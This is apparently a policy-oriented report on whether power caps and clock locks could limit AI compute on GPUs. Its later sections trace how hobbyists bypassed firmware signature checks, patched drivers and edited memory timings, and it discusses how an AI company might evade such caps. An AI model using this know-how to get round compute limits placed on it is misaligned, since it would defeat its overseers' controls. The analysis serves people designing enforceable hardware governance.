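Training can reach a GPU's power limit even at the factory setting. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes tests on NVIDIA's B300 for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. In tests with deliberately oversized matrices, the GPU's status readings showed the power cap limiting it in nearly every sample, and throughput fell along with the SM clock. A single large multiplication with the same number of operations kept a higher clock and hardly slowed,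 so the same amount of arithmetic can run at different speeds under the same power cap.

These limits apply to each GPU separately, but an operator who has to keep a whole cluster under a power limit can choose where to cut power. Li and colleagues built a system that runs prefill and decode on different GPUs and slows the decode GPUs first. With 30% less power and a heavy load of reasoning requests, it completed 78.3% of the work within the promised time, compared with 47.6% for the best of five alternatives. For models that do not reason at length, it kept up with all of the work until the power cut reached 60%. Some customers in these tests had agreed to accept slower replies, which made the task easier. Still, a limit on a building's power would probably reduce AI output by less than the same percentage cut on every chip.

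### Chips, data and cooling

A cap in watts does not determine throughput, even for a fixed workload. Two GPUs of the same model can run at different speeds under the same cap because their silicon differs, they are multiplying different numbers, or one is cooler.

*ClusterBench* (2026) explains that chips of the same design vary in how much current they leak and what clock speed they can reach, and that frequency scaling turns this variation into differences in performance. A chip that leaks more has less of its power allowance left for switching transistors, so its firmware sets a lower clock speed.

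*GEM* (Wawdhane, Kumar and Das, 2026) reports the largest spread. When the same 7-billion-weight language model ran on 128 NVIDIA L40 GPUs, the fastest GPU had 27.7% more throughput than the slowest. The fastest was 10.8% above the average and the slowest was 13.2% below it. Within one eight-GPU server, a gap of up to 7.7% persisted for a week. These figures include the effects of cooling and power management as well as the silicon.

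*PRISM* (Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) reports similar measurements on more than 20,000 GPUs from several generations in Meta's data centres. For the same matrix multiplication, the spread between GPUs ranged from 1.6% to 14%, depending on the hardware and the site. Repeating a multiplication 1,000 times on a single typical GPU gave a spread of 1–6.5%, so at the upper end much of the variation is between chips rather than within them. Among 286,212 fully busy H100s, average SM clocks ranged from about 945 to 1,980 MHz.

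One of the H200s in the Erlangen study consistently drew about 10% more memory power than the rest. Under a power cap, that extra draw reduces the power available to the cores by the same amount.

In large training runs, all the GPUs have to finish a step before the next one begins, so the faster ones wait for the slowest. Golden and colleagues modelled a run in which one H100 ran at 1,200 MHz and the rest ran normally, and checked the result on real machines. The slow GPU increased the 95th percentile of step time by 7–18%, depending on which part of the model it handled. A watt cap that slows some chips more than others could therefore slow a training run by more than the average loss per chip suggests. An owner can recover some of the lost speed by giving the slow chips less work. Wawdhane and colleagues did so for mixture-of-experts models and reduced the time to answer a request by 7.9%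 on average.

Power draw also depends on the numbers being multiplied, because they determine how many transistors switch. If the same value arrives at an arithmetic unit twice in a row, few of its transistors switch, and if the values are random, about half of the input bits flip each time. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) proposes this explanation for why random matrices led to higher power draw in its tests. The GPU tested has 3,456 units for 64-bit arithmetic, each with 192 input bits, so more than 660,000 bits can flip in every clock cycle. In *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, Gregersen, Patel and Choukse also changed the power draw of matrix multiplications by altering only the data, keeping the size and shape of the matrices fixed. They varied how the values were distributed, how similar their bits were and where they sat in the matrix.

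On the H100 and H200, Ujeniya and colleagues found that power draw differed by up to 100 W between random and constant data. If random data would draw 700 W at some clock speed and constant data 600 W, a 600 W cap would slow only the run with random data. Under the cube law, the firmware would have to lower its clock by about 5%. Ujeniya described this effect in a blog post on 32-bit matrix multiplications of identical size. Random matrices ran slowest and constant ones fastest, because the average clock was lower with random data.

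An owner can't exploit this very far, since they can't freely choose a model's weights. The effect matters more for testing, because an inspector who checked a capped GPU with matrices full of one repeated number would measure more throughput than the owner gets from real data.

Cooling affects throughput under a power cap in two ways. Hot transistors leak more current, so a warm chip does less work with the same watts. The chip may also reach its thermal limit while the board is still below its power cap. Golden and colleagues recorded why clocks changed during their matrix tests on GPUs in professionally run data centres, and thermal limits accounted for 76% of the cases.

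The Spark owner who blamed the standard cooling for the 2,100 MHz ceiling reported that the chips ran above 2,500 MHz with the cases off, at least 19% faster. This is one person's recollection, not a controlled test. The owner who lowered the clock found that this cooled the GPU only from 63 to 56°C over the entire range, and that a hot spot elsewhere on the chip stayed above 90°C.

*PACER* (2026) notes that language models switch between heavy and light phases within microseconds, faster than a GPU's power management reacts. Power draw can therefore peak when the chip is already near its limit, and the same program's run time can vary on the same GPU.

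Clock locks avoid the first two of these errors as long as the chip stays below its power limit. But some of Meta's H100s averaged only about 945 MHz when fully busy, and a lock at 1,200 MHz would not have made those chips as fast as the others.

### Which limits bind on which work

Each loss in this table is relative to the same hardware at full power or with an unlocked clock. The figures for matrix multiplication at 500 W and for the A100 at 810 MHz follow from the reported trends.

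| Limit | Workload | Hardware | Does it bind? | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 W cap (of 700 W) | Decode, single requests or short outputs | H200 | No | Under 3% |
| 280 W cap (of 700 W) | Decode, large batches with long outputs | H200 | Yes, for most models | Up to 44% |
| 400 W cap (of 600 W) | Reasoning, one request at a time | RTX PRO 6000 | Trims power only | About 0% |
| 300 W cap (of 600 W) | Reasoning, one request at a time | RTX PRO 6000 | Yes, abruptly | About 68% |
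| 500 W cap (of 700 W) | 64-bit matrix multiplication | H100, H200 | Yes, gradually | About 17% |
| 200 W cap (of 700 W) | Memory bandwidth test | H100 | No | About 0% |
| 200 W cap (of 700 W) | Memory bandwidth test | H200 | Yes, but the board draws 250 W | Some bandwidth |
| 780 MHz lock (of 1,980 MHz) | Decode, short outputs | H200 | Barely | About 1%, at most 4% |
| 1,185 MHz lock (of 1,980 MHz) | Decode, batches of 16 or more with long outputs | H200 | Yes, for conventional models | Over 5% |
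| 810 MHz lock (of 1,410 MHz) | Decode, batches up to 128 | A100 | Barely | Little |
| 810 MHz lock (of 1,410 MHz) | Decode, batches of 256 or more | A100 | Yes, almost in proportion | About 43% |
| 810 MHz lock (of 1,410 MHz) | Prefill | A100 | Yes, almost in proportion | About 43% |
| 1,400 MHz lock (of 2,400 MHz) | Decode | Two DGX Sparks | Slightly | 7% |
| 1,400 MHz lock (of 2,400 MHz) | Prefill | Two DGX Sparks | Yes | About 14% |
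| 800 MHz lock (of 2,400 MHz) | Decode | Two DGX Sparks | Yes | 32% |

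## How did overclockers and miners get past the factory limits?

Until about 2016, owners of graphics cards could get past most factory limits by editing the card's firmware (VBIOS). Overclockers raised the limits on power, voltage, clock speed and temperature. Cryptocurrency miners were more interested in the memory timing table, which sets how long the card waits between the steps of a memory access. Both groups also ran their chips at lower voltages, which often requires no firmware change and gets more work from the same power.

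### Editing the limits

A VBIOS image for AMD's RX 470, a mid-range gaming card from 2016, shows the kinds of limits an owner could edit. TechPowerUp's *AMD RX 470 8 GB BIOS* lists a power limit of 85 W, a current limit of 74 amperes, a maximum temperature of 85°C and eight GPU clock speeds from 300 to 1,210 MHz. (The power limit covers only the GPU chip, so the whole board draws more.) The image also lets software move the power limit by only 5% in either direction, to a maximum of about 89 W. An owner who wanted the chip to draw 100 W therefore had to change the limit in the VBIOS itself.

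The basic safeguard on these tables was a checksum, a number that software computes from all the bytes in the image. A mismatch with the stored checksum reveals accidental damage, but anyone can compute a new checksum for an edited image. *Advanced Tonga BIOS editing* (nerdralph, 2016) describes doing this by saving the edited file again in a program that updated the number. Replacing a cryptographic signature, by contrast, would require the maker's secret key.

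Owners of NVIDIA cards had free BIOS editors for years. The forum post *Guide Nvidia BIOS flashing* describes an early one, NiBiTor, which set the card's clock speeds. For the Kepler generation (the GTX 600 and most of the 700 series), TechPowerUp's *Kepler BIOS Tweaker* (2015) could change clocks, voltages, boost limits, fan speeds and the power limit. The site counted 134,514 downloads of the editor's last version.

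A simpler program for the same cards raised the power limit to 150% of the default and the voltage to as much as 1.2125 V. In *Working BIOS voltage unlocker for Kepler cards*, a forum user tried it on several GTX 680s with their standard coolers. The cards reached 1,359 MHz, up from a stable limit of about 1,300 MHz.

That is a gain of about 5% from a power limit 50% higher. Even under the cube law, 50% more power would raise clock speed by only about 14%, and these chips probably became unstable before they used all the extra power. NVIDIA had already set the cards to run close to the silicon's limit. A legal cap on computation would presumably sit much lower. If it halved a chip's throughput, removing it would double throughput, so the overclockers' small gains are weak evidence of how hard an AI company might try.

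Miners used the same editors. *How to Increase the GeForce GTX 750 Ti Power Target Limit* (Crypto Mining Blog, February 2014) showed them how to raise that card's power limit in the VBIOS, with a warning that going too far could be dangerous.

NVIDIA made BIOS editing harder with the GTX 970 and 980 in late 2014. In the forum thread *Extract and Flash GTX 970 and 980 Firmware*, one owner raised the power limit with the old Kepler editor, but NVIDIA's flashing tool rejected the edited image with a signature error. For a while, owners could flash only official images. Zoson, who started the thread, flashed standard cards with the image from a factory-overclocked GTX 980.

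Hobbyists then released an editor for the new generation and an altered copy of the flashing tool that skipped the signature check. They could bypass the check because it ran in the tool itself, on the owner's computer. TechPowerUp hosted the altered tool as *NVIDIA NVFlash with Certificate Checks Bypassed* (2016) and listed its last version in June 2016.

The edited VBIOS images again brought modest gains, which Zoson estimated at two to four steps of roughly 13 MHz each on the card's clock table. They also made the usual readouts less reliable. The power slider still stopped at 125%, but that was now a percentage of a higher default. A popular monitoring program displayed 1.275 V while several owners measured 1.31–1.32 V on the card. Some boards' voltage regulators had their own limits, which no VBIOS edit could change.

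Users also modified data-centre cards. In the forum thread *WX9100 Power mods*, the first poster had cross-flashed an AMD Radeon Instinct MI25, an accelerator sold for AI work, with the BIOS image of the WX 9100, a workstation card that uses the same GPU. The poster wanted to bring the power limit back to the MI25's level or higher.

Another owner with the same conversion had already done so without flashing the board again. The owner used software on the computer to replace the power table with one from a third card, the Vega Frontier Edition, and then set the GPU's power limit to 300 W. This raised the chip's limit by 36% from the MI25's normal 220 W. The MI25's better-known 300 W rating is for the whole board.

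The same owner warned that the MI25 has only 7 power-supply circuits for its GPU, while related cards have 12, so the circuits heat up quickly. After trying the method, the first poster reported several freezes and a card that would no longer go above 1.05 V. Neither AMD's firmware nor its driver prevented the change, so on this card the power table in the VBIOS was only a default that the computer's administrator could override.

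### Tighter memory timings

Before the Ethereum network stopped using mining in 2022, miners earned its currency, ether, by repeatedly computing a function called Ethash until a result met a target. They measured throughput in megahashes per second (MH/s), or millions of results per second. According to Tom's Hardware, the designers of Ethash made it depend on memory performance to discourage special-purpose mining chips. Each graphics card had to hold a large data file in its memory, and by the time of the site's tests this file no longer fit on 2 GB cards.

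Each hash reads 64 blocks of 128 bytes from unpredictable places in that file, 8,192 bytes in all, and does little arithmetic on them. Mining is therefore memory-bound, like decode. The RX 470, 480, 570 and 580 can all transfer 128 bytes per tick of the memory clock, so one hash takes at least 64 ticks:

maximum hash rate (in MH/s) = memory clock (in MHz) / 64

With memory at 1,750 MHz, the maximum hash rate is 27.3 MH/s. PC Perspective's *A quick look at the Sapphire Radeon RX 470 Mining Edition* (2017) measured about 21.8 MH/s on an unmodified RX 470. If that card ran its memory at 1,750 MHz, it reached about 80% of the maximum.

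Memory bandwidth mattered so much that a newer card could mine more slowly than the one it replaced. OC3D's *AMD's RX 6700 XT is slower at mining than its predecessor* reports 43.5 MH/s for the RX 6700 XT and 54.75 MH/s for the older RX 5700 XT, which has a wider memory bus.

Most of the missing 20% was probably waiting time. A memory chip stores data in rows. To read from a row, the chip has to open it, wait, read the data and close it before opening another row in the same part of the chip. The VBIOS lists the minimum waits, called timings, as numbers of clock ticks, with a separate set for each range of memory clocks. A program that reads long stretches of data opens a row once and reads a lot from it, but Ethash reads from random locations, so it has to open a new row almost every time.

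Miners usually copied the memory timings for a lower clock into the slot for a higher one. In an RX 470 BIOS image on TechPowerUp, the shortest allowed interval between opening one row and the next is 77 ticks at a memory clock of 1,750 MHz and 87 ticks at 2,000 MHz. These intervals last nearly the same time, 44.0 and 43.5 nanoseconds. Using 77 ticks at 2,000 MHz cuts the interval by 11%, to 38.5 nanoseconds.

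Some memory could clearly work that fast. TechPowerUp's *Powercolor RX 480 8 GB BIOS* describes an image for a card with the same type of Samsung memory, and that image has 77 ticks at 2,000 MHz. The image may be the factory original, or the uploader may have edited it.

Raising the memory clock without modifying the VBIOS could slow a card down. Tom's Hardware's *Which GPU Is Best for Mining Ethereum?* found that an RX 470 lost speed when its memory went from 1,750 to 1,775 MHz, because the card switched to looser timings. With a modified VBIOS, it kept the tight timings above 1,750 MHz.

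Miners commonly said that modified timings raised these cards' hash rates from 22–24 MH/s to 29–31 MH/s. Tom's Hardware tuned each card for efficiency, first with the original VBIOS and then with modified timings. The percentages in the last column compare each result with the ceiling from the formula above.

| Card | Memory clock (MHz) | Hash rate (MH/s) | Power (W) | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
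| MSI RX 470 | 1,750 → 1,750 | 21.8 → 24.8 | 115 → 120 | 80% → 91% |
| Sapphire RX 470 Mining | 1,850 → 2,150 | 22.6 → 30.2 | 117 → 143 | 78% → 90% |
| XFX RX 480 | 2,225 → 2,150 | 26.8 → 29.6 | 136 → 140 | 77% → 88% |
| Asus RX 570 | 1,925 → 2,000 | 23.9 → 27.4 | 109 → 112 | 79% → 88% |
| MSI RX 580 | 2,000 → 2,075 | 22.3 → 29.1 | 120 → 143 | 71% → 90% |
| Asus RX 580 | 1,900 → 1,925 | 24.0 → 24.7 | 120 → 120 | 81% → 82% |

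The miners' figures were real, but timings alone did not produce them. Three of the six cards reached 29–30 MH/s, and none reached 31. The MSI RX 470 is the cleanest test of the timings because its GPU and memory clocks did not change, and it gained 14%. The Sapphire card gained 34%, but its memory clock also rose by 16%, so the tighter timings and a faster GPU clock account for about 15%. The XFX RX 480 got 10% faster even though its memory clock went down. The edit hardly helped the Asus RX 580.

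Five of the six cards reached 88–91% of their ceiling, so better timings could not add much more. Faster mining also used up to 26 W more power per card, but on every card the hash rate rose by a larger percentage than the power.

An earlier generation of AMD cards gave a smaller gain. In 2016, nerdralph raised one card's memory clock to 1,625 MHz and tightened its memory timings, which increased its hash rate from just under 21 MH/s to about 22.5 MH/s. Using timings from another manufacturer's card increased it to slightly over 23 MH/s. The modified timings applied only at the overclocked speed, so after a crash the card restarted with its safe factory timings.

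Miners at first copied the timings by hand, but later editors had a button for it, so the technique soon required little skill. In *Modding BIOS with Polaris Bios Editor v1.6.7*, agent412 reported an extra 1 MH/s per card from the one-click version. (Polaris is AMD's name for the GPU family in the RX 400 and 500 series.) SourceForge's *PolarisBiosEditor 1.7.5* (2021) included ready-made timings for several makes of memory.

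At least one manufacturer, Sapphire, included a second VBIOS for miners on its RX 470 Mining card. Tom's Hardware reports that this VBIOS raised the memory clock from 1,850 to 2,150 MHz, tightened the timings, and lowered the GPU's clock and voltage. The testers found that the card needed hardly any further editing.

Shorter waits leave less margin for error. Tom's Hardware had to raise the memory voltage a little to keep its modified cards stable when running 3D graphics, which mining had not required. Above 2,100 MHz, the modified XFX RX 480 also reached its power limit and slowed down until the testers raised that limit in AMD's software.

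The 14% gain on the MSI card is a problem for anyone who hopes to cap throughput by fixing clocks. The same gain would have been possible with both the GPU clock and the memory clock locked, and an inspector who read the two frequencies would have seen no change. Decode would probably gain less than mining from the same edit, because it reads model weights in long stretches and so spends a smaller share of its time opening memory rows.

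### More work from the same watts

Undervolting takes advantage of the safety margin in the voltage-frequency curve. Dynamic power is proportional to V² × f. If a chip needs 1.00 V at a certain clock speed by its factory settings but runs reliably at 0.90 V, its dynamic power at that speed falls to

(0.90 / 1.00)² = 0.81

of the old value, a saving of 19%. The owner can keep the saving, or spend it on speed if a power limit is holding the chip back. With the same dynamic power and a voltage of 0.90 V, the clock could rise by a factor of

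1 / 0.81 ≈ 1.23

which is 23% faster. A board's fixed loads do not change this result. If 100 W of a 300 W cap goes to parts that don't depend on the GPU's voltage or clock, the remaining 200 W still supports a clock 23% higher. They do reduce the saving for an owner who leaves the clock alone, because 19% of 200 W is 38 W, or 13% of the board's total.

The 23% is an upper bound because it assumes the chip stays stable at 0.90 V even at the higher clock, and faster clocks need more voltage. In the earlier example, a 20% lower clock allowed a 10% lower voltage, so voltage changed half as fast as the clock in percentage terms. If that ratio holds and the owner lowers the voltage by 0.10 V at every point on the voltage-clock curve, the chip settles at a clock about 10% higher and a voltage of about 0.95 V. For compute-bound work under a power cap, a gain of about 10% seems more realistic than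 23%.

Miners had a different reason to undervolt. Ethash did not keep the GPU's cores fully busy, so miners could lower the core clock and voltage together and lose almost no hash rate. Tom's Hardware found that the hash rate held steady as the GPU clock fell, until the cores could no longer keep up with the memory. PC Perspective undervolted two RX 470 cards by 20% and lost less than 1 MH/s on each.

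In *GPU SAPPHIRE Pulse Radeon RX 570 ITX*, a forum user who had worked with many RX 470 cards reported that the GPU ran easily at 0.8–0.9 V, compared with a standard voltage above 1.1 V, and drew at least 30 W less at 1,100–1,200 MHz. This is one person's rough figure, but it is plausible. If all of the chip's 85 W limit were dynamic power, the dynamic power formula would predict a saving of 28 W at 0.9 V and 40 W at 0.8 V.

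Three versions of NVIDIA's GTX 1060 provide a better comparison, because Tom's Hardware measured them in the same way:

| Card | GPU clock | GPU voltage | Hash rate | Power | MH/s per 100 W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSI GTX 1060 6 GB | 1,442 MHz | 0.981 V | 24.1 MH/s | 100 W | 24.1 |
| Asus GTX 1060 6 GB | 1,177 MHz | 0.762 V | 23.5 MH/s | 74 W | 31.8 |
| Gigabyte GTX 1060 3 GB | 1,152 MHz | 0.843 V | 23.3 MH/s | 71 W | 32.8 |

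The Asus card did 32% more work per watt than the MSI card. A miner with 10 kW available for graphics cards could run 135 of the Asus cards instead of 100 of the MSI ones, and mine about 32% more. Lower voltage accounts for only part of this gain, because the Asus card also ran at a lower clock speed. The MSI card was at a disadvantage because its voltage stayed the same at every clock speed.

NVIDIA did not let owners modify the VBIOS on any of these cards. Tom's Hardware complained about this but still judged the GTX 1060 the best choice for efficiency. Owners could do without a modified VBIOS because the factory limits are mainly maximums for voltage and power, and owners can choose lower settings without changing them. On many cards, they can lower the voltage with ordinary tuning software. On others, lowering the clock is enough, because the voltage falls with it.

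Owners who run language models often do something even simpler and lower the power limit. In *RTX 3090 Power Limit*, jeanfbrito tested a model with 27 billion weights at six settings. At the default 350 W, the card produced 32.0 tokens per second and drew about 333 W. At 250 W, it produced 31.7 tokens per second and drew 247 W, a third more tokens per joule. At 200 W, however, the SM clock dropped sharply to 480 MHz and the speed fell to 20.6 tokens per second.

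In that test, the card only moved down its factory curve, whereas undervolting changes the curve itself and can let the card hold the same speed at a lower voltage. This helps most when the work is compute-bound and the power cap is already slowing it.

The makers never had much reason to stop owners from undervolting. A lower voltage puts less stress on the chip, and if the owner goes too far, the result is usually a crash or a wrong answer that the owner has to deal with. Undervolting would matter more to a regulator who relied on a power cap, because an undervolted chip can do perhaps 10% more arithmetic within the cap, and power readings would not reveal the gain. The regulator would have to either fix the voltage-frequency curve as well or set the cap low enough to allow for the best undervolt an owner could achieve.

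### AMD's driver check of December 2016

AMD's BIOS images for the Polaris cards carried a signature as well as a checksum, and an editor could not produce a valid signature. AMD's Windows driver checked the signature when the cards launched in 2016. AMD dropped the check in September, eTeknix reports, and for about three months owners could run edited images with the newest drivers.

On 8 December 2016 AMD released a large driver update, Crimson ReLive, that restored the BIOS signature check. According to TechPowerUp's *AMD BIOS Signature Check re-enabled with ReLive, Locks out Polaris BIOS Modders* (2016), the driver would not load if it found a modified image, so Windows fell back on a basic display driver without 3D acceleration. The card still ran the modified VBIOS but was useless for games. Older AMD cards were not affected.

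Commenters in that article's forum thread guessed at AMD's reasons. Some thought AMD wanted fewer warranty claims from people who had damaged their cards. Another pointed out that the update had a feature that changed clock speeds during games, which might behave unpredictably on a card with modified tables.

A workaround appeared in about a day. TechPowerUp's 9 December article described an altered version of the new driver with the check removed. A forum user known as asder00 had posted it, building on another user's work.

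ToastyX's *AMD/ATI Pixel Clock Patcher* soon made this easier. The program was mainly for raising display refresh rates, which it did by altering one file of AMD's driver, and it now removed the signature check from the same file. Each driver update overwrote the altered file, so owners had to run the patcher again. Warp2Search's *AMD/ATI Pixel Clock Patcher 1.4.15* lists the program as compatible with AMD drivers up to version 24.7.1, which came out more than seven years after the check returned.

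The check put some people off. In *Problem flashing original BIOS*, an owner of two modified RX 470 cards described being stuck on a driver from before the update. The owner felt the extra mining speed had not been worth the trouble and wanted to go back to the original images. A commenter in the thread on AMD's check had decided against buying a cheaper card to modify for the same reason. Another replied that patching had become so easy that the check was no longer a real problem.

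Miners with many cards had more to gain, and the same patch worked on every card. AMD also released a beta driver for miners that slightly improved mining speed. Tom's Hardware treated patching AMD's driver as a routine step when it tested its modified cards. AMD seems to have relaxed the rule later. According to *Polaris Bios Editing RX590/RX580/570/560/RX480/470/460*, a forum guide last updated in 2021, newer drivers accepted modified images on the RX 580 and 590, but the RX 480 still needed the patch.

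There is no sign that anyone forged a signature or obtained AMD's key to make these edits work. Neither was necessary, because the program that checked the signature was on the owner's own disk, and the owner could change how it responded to the result. NVIDIA's flashing tool had failed in the same way two years earlier, and a stronger signature would not have prevented either failure.

A software check on an AI data centre's machines would have the same weakness, and the operator would have better engineers than the miners did. Once someone has worked out the patch, the operator can install it on thousands of machines through its existing software distribution system.

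A check works better when someone other than the computer's owner decides what happens if it fails. Two anti-cheat programs for online games, Riot Vanguard and FACEIT, block the patched AMD driver from loading. They also run on the player's computer, but a player who removes them can't join the games that require them. Modified cards could keep mining Ethereum because the network checked only whether the answers were right, not which driver had produced them.

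Manufacturers can also take the decision away from the owner by putting the check inside the chip. In the thread on AMD's check, one commenter wrote that the images for NVIDIA's then-newest cards, the Pascal generation, were "properly locked down" and that owners could not flash modified ones. Another called this a reason to stay with the previous generation.

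## What did signed firmware change?

Signed firmware moved the check on a GPU's code from the owner's computer, where hobbyists had removed it, to the GPU itself. NVIDIA announced the change on 26 September 2014 in a message to the mailing list of Nouveau, an open-source Linux driver for NVIDIA GPUs that outside developers wrote with little help from the company. In *NVIDIA Falcon Microprocessor Security*, NVIDIA's Ritger (2014) wrote that only firmware signed by NVIDIA would be able to use certain parts of Maxwell-generation chips. Ritger called the set of restricted parts "pretty small", expected it to grow slowly in later generations, and suspected that the decision would be unpopular. Only some thermal functions required a signature at first, according to Slashdot's *NVIDIA Begins Requiring Signed GPU Firmware Images*.

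PC Perspective's *NVIDIA gives Nouveau the boot again* (2015) reports that NVIDIA said it required signed firmware to stop fraudsters from modifying slower cards to look like new Maxwell ones. The requirement took effect with the second group of Maxwell chips, used in the GTX 970 and 980. It also affected many people who had no part in the fraud.

### How the chip checks its firmware

Besides its arithmetic cores, an NVIDIA GPU contains several small processors that start the chip, guard its security functions and manage its power. NVIDIA calls their basic design a Falcon. The three relevant here are the power-management unit (PMU), a security engine called SEC2, and the GPU system processor (GSP), which on newer chips does much of the work the driver used to do.

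*Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes three privilege levels for code on these processors. "Heavy-secure" code, whose signature the hardware checks, can access nearly everything on the chip. "Light-secure" and "non-secure" code can access less, and neither can start unless heavy-secure code is already running on one of the processors to load it.

On an Ampere GPU, such as the one in the RTX 3090, the sequence runs roughly like this:

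1. After a reset, the boot ROM checks a program called FWSEC. The boot ROM is permanent code in the chip and serves as the root of trust, while FWSEC sits in the VBIOS. If the signature is valid, FWSEC runs on the GSP with heavy-secure privileges.
2. FWSEC loads a start-up program onto the PMU, with light-secure privileges.
3. When the computer's driver loads, it runs FWSEC again with a different command. FWSEC then sets aside a protected region of the GPU's memory and puts power-management data there.
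4. The driver sends a program called Booter to SEC2. The boot ROM checks Booter's signature and runs it with heavy-secure privileges.
5. Booter checks the GSP's main firmware and starts it with light-secure privileges.

The driver delivers code in this sequence but does none of the checking. Someone who rewrites the driver can send altered firmware to the chip, but the chip will not run it.

The signatures use RSA, a standard public-key method. The Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)* gives the size of each as 384 bytes, or 3,072 bits. NVIDIA computes a hash of the program, a short number h that changes if anyone alters a single byte, and combines it with a secret number d:

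s = h^d mod N

N is a public number of 3,072 bits, and "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N. The chip takes the signature s and a public number e and computes

s^e mod N

NVIDIA chose d and e so that the second formula gives back h. The chip then hashes the code it received and compares the result with h. If they match, the code is exactly what NVIDIA signed. Real systems pad the hash to the full length before signing it. Anyone can compute the second formula, but nobody knows a practical way to produce a valid s for a new program without d.

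A signature is checked when code loads, so the check would be of little use if other software could rewrite the firmware's data afterwards. On Ampere, the protected region prevents this. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *VBIOS*, only heavy-secure code can access the region once FWSEC has set it up. A modified driver on the host computer therefore can't reach the power-management data inside. The documentation doesn't itemize that data, so it is unclear whether it includes the board's power limit.

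Signing also protects only the bytes the signature covers. The GTX 970 and 980 were the first cards with signed Falcon firmware, yet owners kept raising their power limits with edited VBIOS images. The chip's check evidently covered code for the small Falcon processors but not the tables of limits. With Pascal, the next generation, modified images stopped working. A regulator who heard in 2015 that NVIDIA's firmware was "signed" would have learned very little about whether the power limit was secure.

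### The Foundation Security Processor

Some of the many stages in the Ampere sequence are awkward. For example, after Booter finishes, SEC2 needs a further light-secure program, but the host computer can't load light-secure code and the GSP's main firmware lacks the privileges to do it. The GSP has to stop its normal work, briefly run a heavy-secure loader, and then resume.

NVIDIA simplified this on Hopper and Blackwell, the generations of the H100 and B200. These GPUs have a separate Foundation Security Processor (FSP), which starts from its own boot ROM as soon as the GPU has power. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the driver waits for the FSP to finish starting, then sends it a single message with the next program's location, hash and signature, along with a public key and some settings. The FSP checks and starts that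 program, which then checks and starts the GSP's main firmware.

As before, one signed program runs between the boot ROM and the GSP's firmware. But the process no longer uses SEC2, Booter or a second run of FWSEC, which probably leaves fewer places for a mistake.

The signature check works only if the FSP also confirms that the public key belongs to NVIDIA, because the sender supplies that key in the message. Otherwise, a forger could sign altered firmware with their own key and send that key along. Chips usually verify a key by comparing it with a fingerprint in ROM or fuses, although the kernel documentation does not describe that step.

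The FSP also manages configuration settings, called knobs in the documentation, including memory error correction and a confidential computing mode. Each knob has a value for the current session and a stored value that applies at later starts, and software can change knobs without new firmware. None of the documented examples limits throughput. A maker could presumably add one that does, and it would survive a reboot, but it would still need a rule about who may change it.

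### Nouveau as a test of the lock

Nouveau's developers spent years trying to run NVIDIA cards at full speed with their own software, so the project is a good test of the signed-firmware lock. The VBIOS starts an NVIDIA GPU at low clocks, and other software has to raise them. Developers call this reclocking.

They were good at it on the older cards. In September 2016, Herbst (2016), in *Power management update on Nouveau*, listed working core reclocking for most cards up to Maxwell, and memory reclocking for several generations. The project had even reconstructed how NVIDIA's software calculates voltages from the tables in the VBIOS. One of the formulas was

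V = c₀/10 + c₁S/10 + c₂S²/100,000

where S is a calibration number for the individual chip and the three constants come from the VBIOS. A second formula added terms for temperature, because NVIDIA's cards lower their maximum voltage as they heat up. Herbst wrote a tool that compared Nouveau's voltages with those NVIDIA's driver had set.

Nouveau's developers understood the hardware well, but they lacked signed firmware for the PMU on the GTX 900 series, and without it they could not control the fans. Hardware thermal protection and fan control worked only up to the first Maxwell chips. A footnote on Nouveau's status page says that reclocking the later ones requires a fan that the GPU does not control. This suggests that the developers may have been able to change the clocks on these first signed chips. But a driver that speeds up a card without being able to speed up its fan could overheat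 it, and few developers would want to ship that to ordinary users.

NVIDIA supplied some signed firmware, as Ritger had proposed in 2014, but it came late and left out power management. In April 2015, Nouveau could only set up displays on the new Maxwell cards. The signed files for the GTX 900 series appeared in early 2016, as Phoronix's *NVIDIA's Signed Firmware Blobs Land In Linux-Firmware Git* reports, and they enabled 3D graphics but not reclocking.

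The same thing happened with the GTX 10 series. NVIDIA released enough firmware for 3D graphics in 2017, but the clocks stayed where the VBIOS had set them at start-up. Phoronix's *Trying Out Nouveau's Accelerated Pascal Support With DRM-Next, Mesa 17.2-dev* compared the two drivers on four of these cards, using only lighter games because Nouveau was so slow, and found NVIDIA's driver "many times faster". Ekstrand (2022) wrote in *Introducing NVK* that most NVIDIA cards under Nouveau always ran at their minimum clocks and were slower than some integrated graphics, the modest GPUs built into a computer's main processor.

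By then, the firmware lock had also weakened the project. In the 2022 slides *nouveau*, Airlie counted one full-time developer. Work on the signed start-up process took a lot of time, and only NVIDIA could properly debug it. Without reclocking, further work on the driver was also hard to justify, since any improvement would run on a GPU at a fraction of its speed. Nouveau's front page offered "little hope" of reclocking for the GTX 900 series and later cards.

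There is no sign that anyone on the Nouveau project ever forged a signature or found a practical way around the check. That counts strongly in the lock's favor, but the project had less reason to break it than an AI company under a cap would. Anyone who wanted to run the same GPUs at full speed could install NVIDIA's own driver for free. Nouveau is also part of the Linux kernel, whose maintainers would probably not have accepted code that depended on a security exploit. An AI company under a cap would have no such alternative driver and would not need anyone's approval to use an exploit.

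It also helped that these cards start slow. Only signed firmware can properly speed them up, so an owner who removes or blocks it is left with a slow card. With a power limit, the firmware usually holds back a chip that would otherwise run fast, so an owner who manages to disable the part that enforces the limit gets a faster card.

### Full speed through NVIDIA's own firmware

NVIDIA provided the solution for newer cards. Starting with Turing, the RTX 20 generation (2018), its GPUs have a GPU System Processor (GSP) that can take over most of the driver's work. NVIDIA's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware* gives performance as the benefit, because the GSP can access the hardware faster than the CPU can. NVIDIA could also keep its trade secrets on the GSP. Airlie's slides connect this with the company's decision in May 2022 to open-source the remaining part of its Linux kernel driver.

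NVIDIA lets Linux distributors ship the same GSP firmware that its own driver uses. Developers added support for it to Nouveau in Linux 6.7, in late 2023. According to Phoronix's *Nouveau NVIDIA GSP Firmware Support Merged For Linux 6.7*, the GSP handles nearly all of the GPU's start-up and power management. Corbet (2023), in *A Nouveau graphics driver update*, reports that Nouveau could now reclock these GPUs and run them at full speed, as NVIDIA's driver does.

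This had drawbacks. Each GPU needs two firmware files of 20–30 MB. NVIDIA also changes the firmware's interface between versions, so the developers must rework their code to move to a new one. Sensor monitoring did not work in the first release.

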